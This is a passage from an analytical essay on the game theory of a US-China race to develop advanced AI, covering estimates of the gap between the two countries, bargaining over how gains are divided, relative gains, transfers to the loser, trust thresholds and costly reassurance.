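The model also assumes that both states agree on C and know the gap, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Both assumptions matter. If the gap is 0.2 and the leader believes C is 1 while the laggard believes it is 2, the leader pauses anyway and the laggard's best reply is to pause too, which removes the problem of the racing laggard.

Mistakes about the gap can matter just as much. Suppose two states are equal, with C = 1 and σ = 0.2. If each wrongly believes it is 0.2 behind, both race, as the United States did in the 1950s, but if each wrongly believes it is 0.2 ahead, both pause. Overconfidence makes both states more careful here, though it is often dangerous between rivals. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but the results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this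 may be true only in fairly decisive races.

### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

Most estimates put the United States ahead by months. Finke assumes a lead of about seven months. Mozilla estimates that Chinese models that anyone can download are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of downloadable models at four to seven months on hacking tasks alone, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightened restrictions on chips and on the copying of its models.

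The race looks closer when the gap is expressed as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6 percent performance gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent.

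Opinions can differ widely even about a single model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. Days later the American and British governments published their own tests of the model's cyber capabilities (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

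These numbers may be consistent with each other, since a model can come close to the leading one on an average of many tests, some of them easy, and still fail at the hardest kind of work. But a government that wants to believe it is level with its rivals, or comfortably ahead, can find a credible figure to support that belief.

The gap in computing power is much wider. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI also estimates on that page that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

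China won't easily close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China makes in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans a site with at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, but TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to run models on them and has no current plans to use them to train new ones.

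China is only months behind the United States despite having much less computing power, probably in part because it draws on American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, though its range for the number of chips is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

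The useful question for an agreement, which tilmanr and Schaeffer ask, is what the gap between the United States and China would be if the United States slowed down. If China could keep its present pace without American help, a seven-month American pause would use up a seven-month lead. If much of China's progress comes from copying American models, a pause would slow China too and the lead would last longer. Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it treats the gap as fixed, so it may exaggerate how much a cautious leader gives up.

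Their scale can't be converted directly into months. But in the model, a gap of 0.2 is slightly larger than the 0.15 that the laggard gains by racing while the leader pauses. Whether the real gap is "large" therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and how much time China could save by taking risks. A lead of four to nine months might be comfortable during a brief slowdown but disappear during a pause of several years.

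### Whether a leader or a near-equal has more reason to agree

Finke expects that states' incentives to enter an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between leader and laggard. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader is easier to persuade. With σ and the gap both at 0.2, the leader slows down even against a racing laggard once C is above 0.70, while a state level with its rival would need C to be above 2.16. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up with what AI can do. He also worries about leaving AI to authoritarian powers, and this part of a leader's reasoning depends on keeping the lead.

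An agreement also needs the laggard, which requires a higher C than the leader does. Between equals, a shared slowdown is possible once C is above 0.76, but neither side will slow down unless it trusts the other to do the same. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard will join only if C is above 1.57, but trust is then no longer an obstacle, because the laggard can see that the leader would slow down anyway. Agreement is easiest with a gap of about 0.12, where a shared slowdown becomes the only equilibrium at a C of about 1.26, lower than for any other gap.

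A true halt is different if it freezes the present ranking, because the leader keeps its lead and the laggard accepts second place. Suppose each side values the freeze at its chance of winning, 0.73 for the leader and 0.27 for the laggard. The leader then prefers a halt to racing alone when C is above about 0.8, but the laggard does so only when C is above about 3.9. Two equal states prefer a halt when C is above 2.33. Near-equals can therefore agree to a halt at a level of fear too low to persuade a laggard, although they still have to trust each other.

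In other models, the laggard is more restrained. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that when the rewards of being first are high, a deal to share knowledge can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a certain range.

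Whether a state expects the gap to grow or shrink may matter as much as the gap's size. A leader that expects its rival to catch up has a reason to sign while it can still get good terms, and so does a laggard that expects to fall further behind. The late-2026 evidence instead gives each government a reason to wait, because each can find signs that its position may improve. China can point to model scores that have been converging for a year, and the United States can point to a chip gap that Epoch AI expects to widen.

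## How gains are divided

A government that expects its position to improve has a reason to wait before signing an agreement and to ask for more when it does sign. The models described so far mostly leave this out because they treat mutual cooperation as a single outcome. Real negotiators can write many different treaties that would all be better than no treaty, and each side prefers a different one. Two states can therefore both want an agreement and trust each other to keep it, but still never reach one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with this bargaining problem, because states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it.

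### How small a share is too small

Aldana's Chicken and Deadlock examples in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) give each state half of the joint project's benefits, but the formulas work for any share d.

In the Chicken example, the agreement is worth 9d − 0.9 to a state, and the state's own program is worth 0.5. The two are equal when d is about 0.156, so a state offered less than about 16 percent of the gains has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences and will defect whatever its rival does. It would still prefer the agreement to a race, even with a share of zero, because the agreement is much safer.

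Suppose the negotiators settle on 10 percent for A and 90 percent for B. A gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 0.5 by cheating, so it cheats. B expects 7.2 if both keep the agreement, 2.7 if only B keeps it and −4 in a race, so B keeps it even though A cheats. B therefore ends up with 2.7, less than the 3.6 it would have received from an even split that both sides kept.

In the Deadlock example, no division of the gains would make both states prefer the agreement. The agreement is worth 9.75d − 1.75 to a state that receives a share d of the benefits, and a race is worth 4.9, so a state prefers the agreement only if its share is above 68 percent, which is impossible for both states at once. Side payments don't help, because the two states together expect 6.25 from the agreement, however they divide it, and 9.8 from the race. For both states to prefer an agreement with an even split, the joint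 project's benefits would have to be worth more than about 17.7, instead of 13. The game would then become a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the states would still need a way to enforce the agreement.

But the total isn't always fixed. A vaccine design is worth about as much to a country when other countries have it too. If both states could use everything the joint project produced, d would be 1 for each, the agreement would be worth 8 to each, and the Deadlock example would become Chicken. States can't share military superiority or market dominance in this way. So whether they agree can depend on whether each government mainly wants AI for medicines or for an advantage over a rival.

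### Why a lasting agreement can be harder to reach

In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both lose out every day they go without a deal, and the first to give in gets the deal it likes less. States that care more about the future hold out longer, because they place more value on the many years of benefits from the better deal, and another day's delay matters relatively little to them.

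Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is 20 percent better than the worse one and both governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. If they discounted the future by only 2 percent a year, Fearon's formula gives an average of five years. States also settle sooner when the gains will last only a short time. A six-month slowdown should therefore be easier for the same two governments to negotiate than a permanent treaty on who owns the proceeds of superintelligence.

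Patience helps states enforce an agreement in a repeated game, but it also makes them bargain harder over its terms. They have less to gain by holding out for a better deal if AGI could arrive in any month and end the talks, unless one of them expects to win the race.

A state holding out for better terms can look as if it doesn't want a deal. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached with the Soviet Union, which is a Deadlock ranking. Fearon thinks they were waiting for better terms. He cites a 1955 memo in which the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc couldn't match American military output indefinitely and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American official who expects the gap in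 AI chips to widen could reason the same way, and so could a Chinese official who expects the gap between models to close. Wagner's advice to suspect Deadlock could then lead an analyst to give up on a deal that is available on different terms.

Better inspection would not remove this obstacle. Once the superpowers could count each other's missiles by satellite, their main disputes in the SALT I talks were about how many missile defenses each side could have, where they could be placed, and which offensive missiles the limits would cover.

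Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. If the states can propose any split and know each other's position, bargaining theory generally predicts that they will agree at once. If they don't know each other's position, long delays can return, because a state may hold out to show that it can bear the delay. Fearon concedes that the theory gives no clear answer in this case.

Unequal deals are also harder to keep. Suppose cooperation produces total gains of 1 a year, cheating is worth 10 a year until the other side notices, each state loses 1 a year if the deal breaks down, and both discount the future by 10 percent. By Fearon's formula, a state with half the gains will keep the deal if its rival would notice cheating within about 18 months. For a state with a tenth of the gains, the limit is about 13 months. A state that would suffer more from having no agreement will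 tolerate a smaller share.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each state has cared only about what it gets itself. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that scholars who were hopeful about cooperation had misunderstood how anarchy discourages it. On his view, states worry about cheating but also about "relative gains", meaning how much a partner gains compared with them, since today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Grieco expressed this as a formula. If a state gets V and its partner gets W, the state values the outcome at

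V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much it minds the gap.

Suppose an agreement would give a state 1 and its rival 9, and both would get 0 without it. If k is the weight the state puts on the gap between its rival's gain and its own, it values the agreement at 1 − 8k. It therefore refuses the agreement when k is above one-eighth, even though it would gain from it. An even split leaves no gap, so the state would accept it whatever k is.

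Concern about relative gains also makes racing alone more tempting. In the first Stag Hunt described earlier, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to each state, and defecting alone gives 4 to the defector and 0 to its rival. Under Grieco's formula, defecting alone is worth 4 + 4k. When k is above 0.25, this exceeds 5 and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the benefits and harms of AI have not changed.

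Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but found that they matter much less if the states weren't already in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and less again when more than two states compete. For example, suppose a deal would give A 1 and B 1.5, and A cares only about its position relative to its rivals. If B is A's only rival, A refuses because it would lose 0.5 relative to B. If A has another rival, C, that gets nothing from the deal, A accepts because it would lose 0.5 relative to B but gain 1 relative to C. An AI race with two leading powers is therefore close to the case in which relative gains impede cooperation most.

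The political scientist Robert Powell argued that states care about relative gains when a partner could use them to win a war. Suppose a deal gives A 6 and B 4, and the extra strength would later allow A to seize 5 from B. If A would lose only 3 in the war, it will fight, and B should refuse the deal. If A would lose 8, it won't fight, and B can take its 4 without worrying about A's 6. According to an essay on the website E-IR, cooperation is feasible when the expected losses from fighting are large enough to prevent conflict.

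Nuclear weapons would make a war between China and the United States very destructive. If these weapons would still protect a state that lacks AGI, as Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, each country can accept the other gaining somewhat more from an agreement. Both might still worry about losing markets or influence over smaller states, because neither would risk a nuclear war to defend either.

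In his 1998 article, Fearon treats relative gains as a commitment problem. This arises when nobody believes a promise that both sides would like to make, because whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it. Here, a state promises not to use its gains from an agreement against its partner. The threat of retaliation may not make the promise credible, because the partner would by then be weaker. Fearon adds that states could avoid the problem by dividing the gains so that their relative power stays the same, and that those who stress relative gains haven't explained why states can't do this.

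He also found little evidence for the effect in the trade disputes that Grieco and others studied. American, European and Japanese negotiators bargained hard for advantage but showed little sign of fearing later military threats or extortion. AI could be different if its benefits are easier to turn into military force than those of lower tariffs.

### Paying the loser

States could reduce the stakes of a race by agreeing in advance that the winner will compensate the loser. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues doesn't include such a payment, but it is easy to add one. If the winner pays the loser t, first place is worth A − t and second place is worth B + t. The difference between them falls by 2t, so the line between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt becomes

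(0.5 − x)(A − B − 2t).

In the running example, where A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, a transfer of 2 lowers the line from 1.6 to 0.8. With a shared harm of 1, any transfer above 1.5 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With a transfer of 4, first and second place are equally good, so nobody gains by hurrying.

Equal states are as likely to make the transfer as to receive it, so this insurance leaves the expected value of mutual caution at 6. A state with a 73 percent chance of winning, like the leader in Roussel and colleagues' example, would expect to lose 0.92 on a transfer of 2. States can agree on compensation more easily before anyone knows who is likely to win.

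The rules on who must make a transfer matter as much as its size. This table shows a state's expected payoff if it accelerates while its rival stays cautious, with a transfer of 2 and a shared harm of 1. Staying cautious is worth 6, so a rule deters cheating only if that payoff is below 6.

| Rule if one state accelerates | Payoff from accelerating alone |
|---|---|
| No transfer | 6.6 |
| The winner always pays | 5.8 |
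| The winner pays only if both were cautious | 6.6 |
| A cautious winner pays, but a winner that accelerated doesn't | 7.2 |
| A winner that accelerated pays, but a loser that accelerated gets nothing | 5.2 |

A promise to share the gains has no effect on the temptation to cheat if it lapses when a state cheats. If the cautious state would pay after winning but the cheater would not, the cheater is insured against losing and has even more reason to accelerate. The transfer therefore deters cheating only if the parties can collect it from a state that has broken the agreement and won.

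States may well be unable to guarantee the transfer. Once the race is over, the winner has the technology and the loser may have no threat left to make. If each state thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will make the transfer, a promised transfer of 2 is worth 1 in expectation, the line rises to 1.2 and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. Promising a larger transfer gives the winner more reason to break its promise.

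*Sharing the AI Windfall* is an essay about how the United States could trade some of the benefits of AI for other countries' cooperation. It lists several ways to make promises to share these benefits more believable, including a record of keeping smaller promises, treaties ratified by Congress, outside inspectors and penalties agreed in advance. It warns that all of these may fail as a country approaches a decisive advantage, because that country could then break almost any promise with few consequences. Other states might refuse a deal merely because they believed this was about to happen. In the worst case, China might prefer to attack American data centers first.

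Compensation therefore seems least credible when states most need it. If being first is worth only a little more than being second, the winner has reason to pay because it will want to keep trading, but the states had little reason to race. Fearon's view of nuclear weapons only partly resolves this problem, since a country that can resist extortion may still be unable to make the winner pay what it promised.

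### Sharing before anyone has won

One response is to share the gains during development. Suppose the eventual winner will owe the loser 2, and the loser could still do 1 worth of damage to the winner, perhaps by closing its markets. The winner then has reason to pay only 1, so it has to transfer the other 1 before development ends. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes small, reversible steps. China could halt its most advanced work without dismantling its program, and restart if the United States broke its word. Each party could also place valuable assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the agreement.

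Such steps protect China only if it could restart quickly enough to matter. A paused program loses staff and falls behind on hardware, so the option to restart protects China less each year. If the two sides also exchange research results, neither has to wait long to benefit, but the side that is behind catches up. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would be closer than before, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead that both sides know about makes the winner less careful.

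In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a report from the research organization GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three kinds of things states could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Sharing could make a race less intense, they note, by making losing seem less harmful. In the RAND model, this means raising B. They also point out that sharing may be unnecessary if ordinary markets spread the benefits anyway, noting that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models. But a government may keep the most powerful systems, which are probably the ones its rival fears, off the market.

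**Access to models.** The United States could let China use an advanced model through American servers, with monitoring and filters. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests offering models one to three generations old, or narrow systems for uses such as healthcare. Server access is fairly safe for the United States to offer because it could withdraw it at any time, but for the same reason China could not count on keeping it. Clare and colleagues warn that some arrangements would create a dependence that the leading states could exploit. Old models would also do little to persuade a country whose own models are only months behind.

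**Compute.** Chips might interest China more, because its gap in computing power is much wider. The United States can't easily take chips back after delivery, which makes the offer more believable. China could also use them to train a rival system, so *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests hardware that would run existing models or allow only limited training. Spreading resources more widely could also slow progress at the frontier, which Clare and colleagues consider a drawback but which would be an advantage for states that are trying to slow down.

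**Joint ownership.** A joint project could give each state a share from the start, so that none would have to ask a winner for payment later. Clare and colleagues describe a proposed fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. It would still depend on the companies' home governments letting the dividends leave the country. A partner would have more protection if it could vote on how to develop and use the most advanced systems, but the country hosting the data centers might still be able to take them over. In *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, Fedasiuk warns that a US-led multinational AI project would provoke a backlash if Washington treated its partners as vassals instead of stakeholders. His project is a coalition of free societies, so it would not by itself solve the problem of sharing with China.

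**Conditional access.** States' access to benefits could also depend on their following common safety rules. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, recommends offering early access to AI's commercial products alongside penalties for breaking the rules. In Aldana's examples, a similar threat of exclusion deterred cheating in Chicken but not in Deadlock. Conditional access is better suited to states that can't build comparable systems themselves than to a close rival.

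*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. The boundary is fuzzy, since a large enough irrevocable payment also gives the recipient power. But the essay argues that benefits alone might not persuade China to stop its most advanced work, because the United States could later cut them off and leave China with little. This seems right, since a state that gives up its own program needs something its rival can't take back. A government determined to preserve its lead will be most reluctant to give anything it can't take back.

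### The risk of spreading dangerous capabilities

Sharing AI can also spread the ability to do harm. Clare and colleagues mention surveillance and the development of biological weapons, and add that wider access could intensify competition and make development less safe. In his chapter on AGI, Fearon predicts that the most worrying effect on national security will be to help individuals and small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this, but expects prevention to be extremely difficult because the same systems would have many valuable uses.

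The risk limits how much sharing is worthwhile. In the RAND example with a shared harm of 1, a transfer that makes restraint possible raises each state's payoff by 1, from 5 in a race to 6. If the sharing itself lowers each state's payoff by more than 1, both would have been better off racing without it.

Sharing money avoids most of this danger, although the recipient could spend it on its own AI program. Defensive tools, such as systems that improve cybersecurity or detect new pandemics, are also less risky to share. Both countries would benefit from them, but they would do little to compensate a government that believed its rival was about to gain lasting military superiority.

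## Mistrust and differing beliefs

Two governments can end up racing to develop AI even if they agree on how to divide the gains and both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. In a Stag Hunt, each state wants to hold back only if it expects the other to. Jervis lists reasons why a hunter might doubt companions who all prefer stag to rabbit. One of them may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or may suspect that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing the doubt gives the others more reason to leave, because they then expect the doubter to leave. States also worry that today's leaders can't bind their successors.

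### How much trust restraint requires

Let q be the probability that a state's rival will cooperate, as the state sees it. The state expects q × CC + (1 − q) × CD if it cooperates and q × DC + (1 − q) × DD if it defects. Cooperating is better when q is above

(DD − CD) / [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)].

The trust threshold is how likely a state must think its rival is to hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice. It equals (DD − CD) / ((DD − CD) + (CC − DC)), where DD − CD is what a state loses by holding back while its rival races, and CC − DC is what it loses by racing while its rival holds back. In a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5 for CC, 4 for DC, 2 for DD and 0 for CD, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or 67 percent.

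In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, the formula becomes very simple. Accelerating gains a state (0.5 − x)(A − B) whatever its rival does, but brings on the shared harm c only if the rival is cautious. The expected cost of accelerating is therefore qc, and the trust threshold is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the top line is 1.6.

| Shared harm (c) | Confidence in the rival's restraint that a state needs |
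|---|---|
| 1 | No level is enough (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 16% |

Suppose that c is 2 and each state is 70 percent sure that the other will be cautious. Each then expects 4.92 from caution and 5.12 from accelerating, so both accelerate. Each gets 4, but would have got 6 if both had been cautious. This happens even though neither wanted to exploit the other and each thought the other would probably hold back.

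The trust that states need falls with their fear of an accident and rises with their fear of losing. In Papenhausen's model, if the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state needs 44 percent confidence in its rival when losing is as bad as winning is good, and 62 percent when losing is three times as bad.

### When one state is less worried than the other

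Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, which they list as a limitation of their model. Suppose instead that state A puts c at 5 and state B puts it at 1. B then does better by accelerating, whether or not A does. A can work this out, so it puts the chance that B will hold back at zero, below the 32 percent A needs to hold back itself. A expects a payoff of −0.6 if it holds back alone and 1 if both accelerate, so it accelerates too.

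The less worried state therefore decides the outcome. If new research persuaded A that c was 50, A would still race, unless it thought its own project would add to the danger. If the research instead raised B's estimate of c from 1 to 2, both could hold back, provided B was at least 80 percent sure that A would hold back too. A campaign to warn governments about AI could easily achieve little if it focuses on the one that is already worried.

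### Knowing that the other side knows

Two states can both be worried and still race because neither knows what the other believes. Suppose states A and B both put c at 5, but each thinks the other might put it at 1 and race regardless. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is equally worried, but also thinks that B sees only a 20 percent chance that A is worried. If so, even a worried B will accelerate, because 20 percent is below the 32 percent it needs to hold back. A therefore expects B to accelerate and does the same. If B reasons in the same way, they race even though each thinks the other is probably worried too.

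A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Abraham and colleagues think incentives will keep favoring acceleration until states have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers. States can coordinate without complete certainty. In the example, it would be enough for each to be at least 32 percent confident that the other was worried and had the same confidence in return.

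This is a good reason for governments to assess the danger together and in public. Washington and Beijing could reach identical conclusions in secret reports without either knowing what the other believes. With a joint report, each would know what the other had read. But even common knowledge of the danger doesn't guarantee restraint, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Each state also has to expect the other to choose the better equilibrium, mutual restraint.

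### Why defensive intentions are hard to show

Mistrust also comes from the security dilemma, because preparations for defense can look like preparations for attack. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid Germany's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. The British insisted that Germany's new navy could only be a weapon against them, but they often overlooked how threatening their own navy seemed to Germany.

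The dilemma nearly disappears if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort can't advance into another country, so a state that relied on forts would frighten nobody. Peaceful states could recognize one another, and they would have warning when a neighbor began to build offensive weapons. But many weapons can serve both purposes. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, for example, yet Egypt needed them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

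AI is an especially hard case because the same system has so many uses. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's. Even research on controlling AI could make a military system more dependable. In her volume with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps adds that rivals can count missiles but can't easily observe progress in private code, data and computing clusters. Brundage, in the same volume, thinks AI's mixture of civilian and military uses could lead states to assume the worst about their rivals' progress and aims.

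A government that speeds up only because it wants the first superintelligence to be safe may look like one that wants to dominate. Its rival then speeds up too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to hurry. Jervis warns that such mistakes are likely because states underestimate how threatening they are to others.

Some cases are still clearer than others. The British foreign secretary John Simon answered de Madariaga's kind of argument by pointing out that things can fall clearly on either side of a line even when the line isn't sharp. An AI system that monitors sewage for new viruses is fairly obviously defensive. The distinction is hardest to draw for general-purpose frontier models, which an agreement would most need to cover.

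### Reassurance that costs something

A state that prefers mutual restraint can try to prove it by taking a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of his model in which a state is either benign, with Stag Hunt preferences, or hostile, with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, and neither state knows the other's type.

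| | CC | DC | DD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Hostile** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A benign state will cooperate only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that its rival is also benign. If two benign states each put that chance at one in three and interact only once, they will race.

Kydd's solution is to play a trial round first, with all payoffs multiplied by α. If α is very small, a hostile state will cooperate in the trial to win its rival's trust, then exploit that trust when more is at stake. If α is very large, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. If each state believes there is a one in three chance that the other is benign, the trial separates the two types when α is between about 0.67 and 2. Only benign states then cooperate in the trial, so two benign states will recognize each other and cooperate in the main round.

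In this model, a suitable first step exists however little the states trust each other, but it becomes harder to find as trust falls. If each state's initial trust, t, is below one-half, the size of the step, α, has to lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). When t is 10 percent, that range is only 0.20 to 0.25. A government would have to judge the size of its step very precisely while guessing how much its rival trusted it.

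Suppose a government's AI models find serious flaws in the software that runs a rival's power grid. The government could report the flaws so that the rival can repair them. This would be some evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government would be less willing than a benign one to give up a means of attack. But the rival couldn't see which flaws the government had kept to itself.

The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also suggests that the United States visibly refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. He doesn't expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little, but he thinks they could be a basis for further steps. By Kydd's reasoning, China would learn more from the visible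 restraint than from the promise, since a state planning to break the promise could make it as easily as one planning to keep it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums. The results went in the direction the theory predicted. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high. As those stakes rose, the share of first-round cooperators who were benign went from under 60 percent to nearly 85 percent. But when the initial chance that a partner was benign was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Although students playing for a dollar may behave differently from governments, the experiment was a fairly easy test of the theory because the players knew the exact payoffs and the exact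 chance that a partner was benign, which governments never do.

### Why states exaggerate or hide

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two governments disagree, one must know something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it. Fearon argues that they often don't because each also wants a better deal, which gives it a reason to mislead the other.

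He is writing about states' willingness and ability to fight, but the reasoning also applies to fear of AI. State B, which puts c at 1, expects 6.6 if it races while A holds back, compared with 5 if both race. B therefore has an incentive to claim that it is terrified of an accident. A state that really was terrified would say the same thing, because it also wants its rival to hold back, so A learns nothing from the claim.

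When states bargain over the terms of an agreement, they are tempted to do the opposite and appear calm, because a state that badly fears a race will accept a smaller share of the gains to avoid one. Their rivals therefore can't assume that either alarm or calm is sincere.

Governments have discounted true warnings for this reason. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

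States can also exaggerate their progress in AI to win concessions, or hide it to avoid theft or attack. Sometimes a state can't prove its strength without reducing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance. Japan had reason to correct the Russians, who might then have offered better terms. But the Russians wouldn't have believed a mere announcement, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare. An AI system that can break into a rival's networks presents the same problem, because demonstrating the method would help the rival block it.

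Even if states shared information honestly, they might still disagree about AI. Fearon allows that analysts can draw different conclusions from the same facts when the subject is complex enough. This seems likely for the danger of superintelligence, since researchers who read the same papers disagree widely about it.

### Whether faster development would reduce mistrust

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, and she thinks it would reduce miscalculation if rivals could follow it through signs such as published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use. Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders foresee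 how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies under which they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other faster than people can understand what is happening. If the balance of power could change within weeks, a state might feel that it had to strike before it was sure of the facts.

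Kreps recommends both openness and speed, but the case for openness is stronger. Evidence that a rival is holding back can raise a state's confidence above the trust threshold. But in the RAND model, racing ahead counts as defecting, so an open race would only show each state that the other wasn't holding back. Openness is also hard to achieve. Kreps acknowledges that it poses its own Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress to a secretive rival puts itself at a disadvantage.

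Kreps's historical comparison doesn't support speed either. The superpowers became less likely to blunder into war after years of diplomacy, military contacts and new thinking about deterrence, and Brundage says AI may not leave time for that. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then makes such a long period of uncertainty look unlikely, so there is less to gain by shortening it.

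Mazarr thinks that if superintelligence arrives through many small steps, and unevenly across fields, no single step will give one country control over another, and leaders will have less reason to take desperate action. But he allows that leaders who expect a sudden leap might still act rashly.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so describing AI development as a race may help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave an early warning about the risk of this rhetoric, though they thought it also reflected real changes, such as China's ambition to lead in AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that there was no arms race but warned that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett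 School (2026) argues that the accuracy of the race idea matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling.

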